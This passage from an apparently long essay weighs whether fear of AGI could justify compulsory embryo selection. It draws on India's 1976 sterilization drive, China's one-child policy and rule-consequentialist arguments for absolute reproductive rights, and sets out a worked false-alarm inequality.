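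It could be very tempting to make an exception. Suppose a mandate would make the enhanced cohort ready in year 40, while persuading volunteers would take until year 45. With a 5% yearly chance of AGI, and the illustrative 7.5% chance that the remaining steps succeed, having the cohort ready five years earlier has about a 1-in-460 chance of preventing a catastrophe. In expectation, that would save some 17 million lives.

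Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons for still rejecting coercion. He treats urgency as a warning sign, because panic about the future of a nation or race helped eugenicists set aside their liberal principles. He also does not trust the state to make these decisions, because officials have little personal stake in a particular child, the science is complicated, and states have a terrible record in this area. He compares a policy of giving children good traits to a policy of making people say good things, which sounds reasonable but becomes troubling when one imagines a government ministry enforcing it.

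He also regards the right to refuse as part of a political bargain. Many people find germline engineering abhorrent, and he thinks they are owed at least a guarantee that nobody will ever force them to use it. This fits well with his fear of AI, because someone who wants the technology soon needs the public to tolerate it, and people are less likely to do so if they suspect a mandate will follow. But the incentive to keep the bargain would weaken once clinics were well established and no longer needed their opponents' tolerance.

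Timing also gives him some protection against the charge that his argument licenses coercion. As with emergency powers, a danger near enough to tempt officials to use force would probably arrive before the children grew up, while a distant one would leave time to find volunteers. The hard cases are the dangers in between, where a mandate might save a few useful years. His principle can hold in those cases only if people refuse to act on a calculation that favours coercion, and his distrust of officials is a better reason to refuse than the bargain is.

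Settling in advance who may decide that an exception is "absolutely necessary" would help. While discussing tall sons, Benson-Tilsen tentatively suggests that the state should ban a genetic choice only if about 95% of voters agree in a referendum. He does not apply this requirement to mandates, but it would make them almost pointless, since a government that could persuade 95% of voters to require embryo selection would find plenty of people willing to use it voluntarily.

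## Sterilization and birth limits against overpopulation: the record of forecast emergencies

Benson-Tilsen's distrust of officials rests partly on history. In the 20th century, India and China coerced parents because of forecasts about overpopulation. No government has yet done so because of a forecast about AI, but enough time has passed to compare the overpopulation forecasts with what happened.

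### India's sterilization drive

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. *Famine 1975!*, published a year earlier by William and Paul Paddock, classed India as a country that food aid could not save. Many Indians shared the fear because the country had recently suffered serious food shortages. The historian Ramachandra Guha, quoted in Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations*, writes that everyone considered family planning "vital if the nation hoped to survive".

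The emergency that made India's sterilization drive possible was political and had little to do with food. In June 1975 a court convicted the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, of electoral malpractice, and later that month she declared a national emergency (Singh and Vincent, *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence*, 2026). Her government detained nearly 35,000 people without trial and censored newspapers before they were printed, according to India's Press Information Bureau. Critics therefore had few ways to report what was going wrong with the drive, which began in April 1976 under the direction of her son Sanjay.

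India's central government gave each state a sterilization target and tied its aid to the results. For 1976–77 the targets totaled 4.3 million sterilizations and the states reported 8.1 million, according to figures a later commission of inquiry collected (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Data on Sterilization*, 2025). Madhya Pradesh reported nearly four times its target, and Delhi nearly five times. Most of the patients were men, because a vasectomy is quick and because most of the people whose jobs the state could threaten were men.

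According to EBSCO, the central government never officially approved forced sterilization, but the rewards and penalties were often coercive in practice. State governments withheld pay from teachers until they were sterilized or recruited enough other people for the operation. Families needed a sterilization certificate to get housing, irrigation water or ration cards. Scroll.in reports that patients at Delhi's free government hospitals had to show a certificate or pay. Police also used violence. According to The Luminary, a doctor told the commission that officials trying to meet quotas habitually dismissed medical objections. The commission heard of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and received 548 complaints about the sterilization of unmarried people.

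Indira Gandhi called an election in 1977 and lost. Opponents had used a slogan about the sterilization drive that many voters understood as a call to throw her out and save their manhood. The governments that replaced her did not resume the drive.

The drive may not even have reduced births. Singh and Vincent used a survey of about 54,000 households from 1986–87 to compare districts where sterilizations had risen most steeply with the rest. They found no evidence that coercion had lowered fertility, and some signs that couples who already had two or more children went on to have slightly more. But when they measured coercion by the share of couples sterilized instead of the increase, the pattern reversed. Comparing districts also cannot show the drive's national effect. Still, eight million sterilizations should have had a clearer effect. One likely reason they did not is that the quotas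 counted operations, not births, so officials got as much credit for sterilizing an old man as a young one.

The harm is easier to find. In the districts with the steepest increases, murders later rose by about 17% and reported rapes by about 33% relative to other districts. The difference lasted for decades. Better reporting may explain part of the increase in rapes, but probably not the increase in murders.

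The famines of the 1970s killed a few million people worldwide, not the hundreds of millions Ehrlich forecast, and India's harvests grew faster than its population. Indian women now have about two children each, and Gulf News' *A population control policy stuck in the past* attributes the fall in birth rates mainly to social and economic progress.

### China's missile scientist

China's leaders got their forecast from Song Jian, a missile expert. He had trained in the Soviet Union in cybernetics, the study of how to control machine systems, and had the backing of Mao's trusted science adviser, according to UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010). He borrowed his approach from the Club of Rome, an international group whose computer models showed economic and population growth ending in collapse. Greenhalgh's *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy*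 (2003) showed that the one-child policy's core ideas came from Western science, although Americans often took the policy for a product of communist ideology.

Song's projections "wowed" the audience when he presented them at key meetings on population policy, Marketplace (2010) reports. Few people there could have checked his work. *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) argues that he persuaded the leadership that limiting nearly every couple to one child was the only solution. The campaign for smaller families had begun without him in 1971, but he helped settle an argument about how far it should go.

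Song's best-known projection, made with a colleague named Li, was that China would have more than three billion people by 2050 if women went on having three children each. The arithmetic is sound, since at that rate each generation is about 40% larger than the one before. But the projection held fertility constant just after it had halved, from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade. An essay by surse, *the bomb that worked*, compares Song to Adam Smith's "man of system", who arranges people like chess pieces and forgets that each can move by itself.

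A defender of Song could say that the projection was only meant to show what would happen if fertility stopped falling. The government's campaign had caused some of the decline, and relaxing it might have reversed the trend. That was a good reason to continue something like the existing policy, but not to halve the number of children a couple could have. The leadership rejected a milder plan from another Chinese expert, Liang, who proposed a limit of two children with late marriage and long gaps between births. Researchers calculated in 1985 that his plan could have kept the population below the official target of 1.2 billion in 2000, though this may have been optimistic, since China missed the target even with the stricter policy.

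The limit lasted until 2015, although from the mid-1980s most rural couples could have a second child if the first was a girl. Parents who broke it typically had to pay two to seven years' income, and officials in many places forced women to have abortions or sterilizations. China's population peaked at about 1.4 billion, and the government now urges couples to have more children.

### How much did coercion achieve?

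Fertility also fell steeply in countries that did not punish parents for having too many children. Women in Thailand and South Korea, like those in China, were having nearly six children each in the mid-1960s, and the average in both countries is now well below two. Many demographers conclude that China's fertility would have fallen a long way without the one-child rule, and some estimate that the rule prevented only about 100 million births.

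Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, thinks the critics understate the restrictions' effect. He projected China's population from 1970 as if its fertility had followed that of other countries. Using Vietnam, which had a two-child policy with much lighter fines, he found that the restrictions had made China's population 360 million smaller by 2015. Using 16 countries that the critics had chosen, he got 520 million and attributed 400 million of that to the one-child rule. He argues that China reached very low fertility two or three decades earlier than its income would predict.

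No comparison country is quite like China, so the true figure is uncertain, but Goodkind's case is strong enough that nobody should claim coercion never works. It reduced births in China, probably by a great many, but it may not have prevented a catastrophe. Even on his highest estimate, China without any restrictions would have had about 1.9 billion people in 2015. They might have been poorer, and the environment might have suffered, but nobody has shown that the country would have collapsed.

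### A consequentialist case for absolute rights

India's record suggests a way for even consequentialists to defend absolute rights. If people in power regularly overestimate both the emergency and the usefulness of force, an absolute ban on reproductive coercion could have better results than letting them decide case by case.

The English philosopher R. M. Hare provided the framework for this argument by dividing moral thinking into two levels. In everyday life, people should follow firm principles without calculating. When they have the time and information to think critically, they should ask which everyday principles would have the best results if people followed them. Mackie (1984), in *Rights, utility, and universalization*, lists six reasons why a utilitarian thinking critically would choose firm principles. People lack the time to calculate, and they lack the information. Their own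 interests distort their judgment. They may be too weak to act on their conclusions. Others will cite a justified exception as a precedent for an unjustified one. Finally, people will ignore a morality that asks too much of them.

Several of these fit the Indian case closely. Indira Gandhi declared the emergency when her own office was in danger. Officials whose careers depended on quotas had a motive to believe that the quotas were necessary. Self-interest explains less about Song, who seems to have trusted his equations. He was overconfident in a method that had worked on missiles, and a rule against coercion would also protect people from that kind of mistake.

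The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) adds that breaking rules can damage trust. If people know that others will break a rule whenever the benefits seem to outweigh the harms, they cannot rely on it. Philosophers disagree about how serious this would be, but India may be an example. In the districts where coercion had been greatest, births rose around 1982, after Indira Gandhi had returned to power. Singh and Vincent suggest that couples may have hurried to have children in case the sterilizations started again.

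Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Benson-Tilsen used to work, made a related argument in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* in October 2008. He suggests that people evolved to believe sincerely that they should take power for everyone's benefit, and then to use it for their own. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware". He argues that someone who knows about the flaw should distrust the feeling that a harmful act is justified, and should follow rules such as "do not murder even for the good of the tribe". He still regards this as consequentialism because the rules are chosen for their results.

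If a careful official tried to estimate the bias and correct for it before calculating, the mind making the correction would have the same flaw, as Yudkowsky argued in another essay that month. He also noticed that people who think they have outgrown a moral rule nearly always want a looser one, though a better understanding should sometimes lead to a stricter one. Yet he was not sure that any rule should hold in every conceivable situation.

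Hare had a similar problem. He conceded that in some very unusual situations the best act might be one that ordinary principles forbid, and he thought those principles had no authority there because people had developed them for normal life. Mackie discusses this concession in the same essay, published in Frey's *Utility and Rights* (1984). Possible human extinction is about as unusual as a situation can be, so the defence is weakest where the AI argument would apply, even though officials would have less experience to guide them there than anywhere else.

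### The false-alarm inequality

How often must officials be wrong for the absolute rule to do better? Let *q* be the share of declared emergencies that are real. Let *C* be the cost of coercing people over a false alarm, and *B* the net benefit of coercing them when the danger is real. The absolute rule wins if

(1 − *q*) × *C* > *q* × *B*.

To put a number on *C*, suppose a forced sterilization is a thousandth as bad as a death. If all of India's 8.1 million operations in 1976–77 were forced, which overstates the coercion, their harm and the 1,774 deaths are together equivalent to about 10,000 deaths. If coercion in a real emergency would prevent a famine and save 100,000 lives on balance, the absolute rule does better as long as fewer than 1 in 11 declared emergencies are real. A share that low seems quite possible for a government like Indira Gandhi's.

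For extinction, with eight billion lives at stake, the absolute rule is better only if fewer than 1 in 800,000 declared emergencies are real. The superforecasters' 0.4% is thousands of times higher. If a thousandth of a death seems far too little for a forced sterilization, making *C* a hundred times larger raises the threshold to only about 1 in 8,000. A record of false alarms, however bad, cannot justify an absolute rule when the danger is this large.

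But the calculation assumes that coercion always prevents the disaster. Let *L* be the number of lives at stake, and *e* the share of real disasters that coercion would prevent and milder measures would not. The people coerced bear the cost whether or not the danger is real, so *B* is *e* × *L* − *C*, and the inequality simplifies to

*C* > *q* × *e* × *L*.

With *C* at 10,000 deaths, the absolute rule wins if *e* is below the figure in the table.

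| Share of declared emergencies that are real | Famine that would kill 10 million | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 in 250 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 0.4% | 1 in 4 | 1 in 3,200 |

Halving *q* has the same effect in the formula as halving *e*, but *e* could plausibly be much smaller. Nobody has good grounds for putting the danger from AI below one in a million, but there may be good grounds for thinking that coercion would add nothing to what volunteers could achieve. In that case *e* is zero, and the absolute rule holds however likely extinction is. If coercion would make things worse, by provoking a backlash or speeding up AGI, *e* is negative, and the case for the rule gets stronger as the stakes rise.

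The consequentialist argument for absolute reproductive rights therefore depends mainly on whether coercion works. India's record supports the argument, but China's supports it only in part, because coercion there achieved its immediate aim. The mandate imagined in the last section, with about a 1-in-460 chance of preventing a catastrophe, would easily override the absolute rule if that estimate were right. A consequentialist who wants to keep the rule has to argue that officials cannot tell such a mandate from one that would do nothing or backfire.

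### Hooker's exception for disasters

The philosopher Brad Hooker thinks that the right moral rules are those that would have the best results if nearly everyone in each new generation accepted them. He takes into account the effort of teaching the rules, which favours simple ones. Too many exceptions also tempt people to decide that one covers whatever they already want to do. Hooker still includes an exception for preventing disaster, so his rules do not make rights absolute. Without that exception, people would have to keep a promise even if a city burned down as a result.

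What counts as a disaster depends on the rule it would justify breaking. Woollard (2022) points out in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* that one death is bad enough to justify breaking a promise, but not to justify cutting off somebody's legs. On this approach, a disaster that justified compulsory sterilization would have to be very large.

The exception is also vague. Leonard Kahn imagines a demon who will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should lie, and he should still lie if the demon threatens one Londoner fewer, and so on. Kahn thinks the best set of rules contains an exact number at which John should stop lying. Woollard replies that a single tortured Londoner would be enough to justify a lie, and that if John had to cut off Harriet's finger instead, no exact number would make sense. People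 could not learn a separate number for every rule, or believe that one victim more or less could decide whether to break it. She is probably right about personal morality. A vague exception is more dangerous in government, because the officials who want to use it also decide whether it applies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia says that the disaster exception in Hooker's theory applies only when far more expected value is at stake. On that reading, even a small chance of extinction might count as a disaster, and compulsory IVF might qualify, since the illustrative programme would save 16 million lives in expectation. But Hooker's theory judges an exception by what happens when people accept it. If officials learned that they could coerce people whenever a model showed enough expected lives at stake, Song's projections would have met that test.

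A narrower exception would serve Hooker's purpose better. It could let officials coerce people only when the danger is clear and there is strong evidence that the measure will prevent it. That would permit one forced injection certain to save humanity but would have ruled out India's sterilization drive. It would probably have ruled out China's birth limits too, because the evidence that they would avert a catastrophe was much weaker than the evidence that they would reduce births.

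Hooker also thinks people must make extreme sacrifices when nothing else can save a significant proportion of humanity. A woman could therefore have a duty to volunteer for a programme that was sure to prevent extinction, but that duty would not settle whether the state could force her to take part.

### What the record leaves open

India and China are a poor sample of forecast emergencies because they are famous for the harm their programmes did. Adding other well-known programmes does not correct this bias. American states sterilized women they called "feeble-minded" until the late 1970s, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, but historians also study those cases because of the harm done. If ten coercive programmes failed and ten succeeded, but people remembered every failure and only one success, they would conclude that coercion fails 91% of the time, because it failed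 in ten of the eleven cases they recalled.

India's campaign against smallpox succeeded just before the sterilization drive. The historian Paul Greenough has documented how, in the campaign's last years, vaccinators sometimes forced their way into homes and vaccinated people against their will. India recorded its last case caught within the country in 1975. Some of that force may have been unnecessary, but the disease was already present, the vaccinators knew that the vaccine worked, and vaccination takes much less from a person than sterilization does. The campaign's success counts against a rule that forbids all coercion in medicine, but much less against the narrower claim that people have an absolute right over reproduction.

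The record also cannot include an extinction, because no one would survive to record it, so even an unbroken series of false alarms about extinction is very weak evidence that the next one is false. Smaller disasters are more informative, and governments have missed some of them, as when many were slow to take COVID-19 seriously in early 2020. Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress more often than they have exaggerated it.

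Some alarms look false only because people acted on them. Chemists warned in the 1970s that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer is recovering. The fear of famine in India may be another example. After the shortages of the mid-1960s, the government imported large amounts of high-yielding wheat seed, and harvests rose sharply within a few years. If the new wheat prevented a famine, the people who raised the alarm were partly right, and *q* should be higher than the failed forecasts suggest. But much of the increase in harvests came before the sterilization drive began, and farmers planted the wheat without being forced to.
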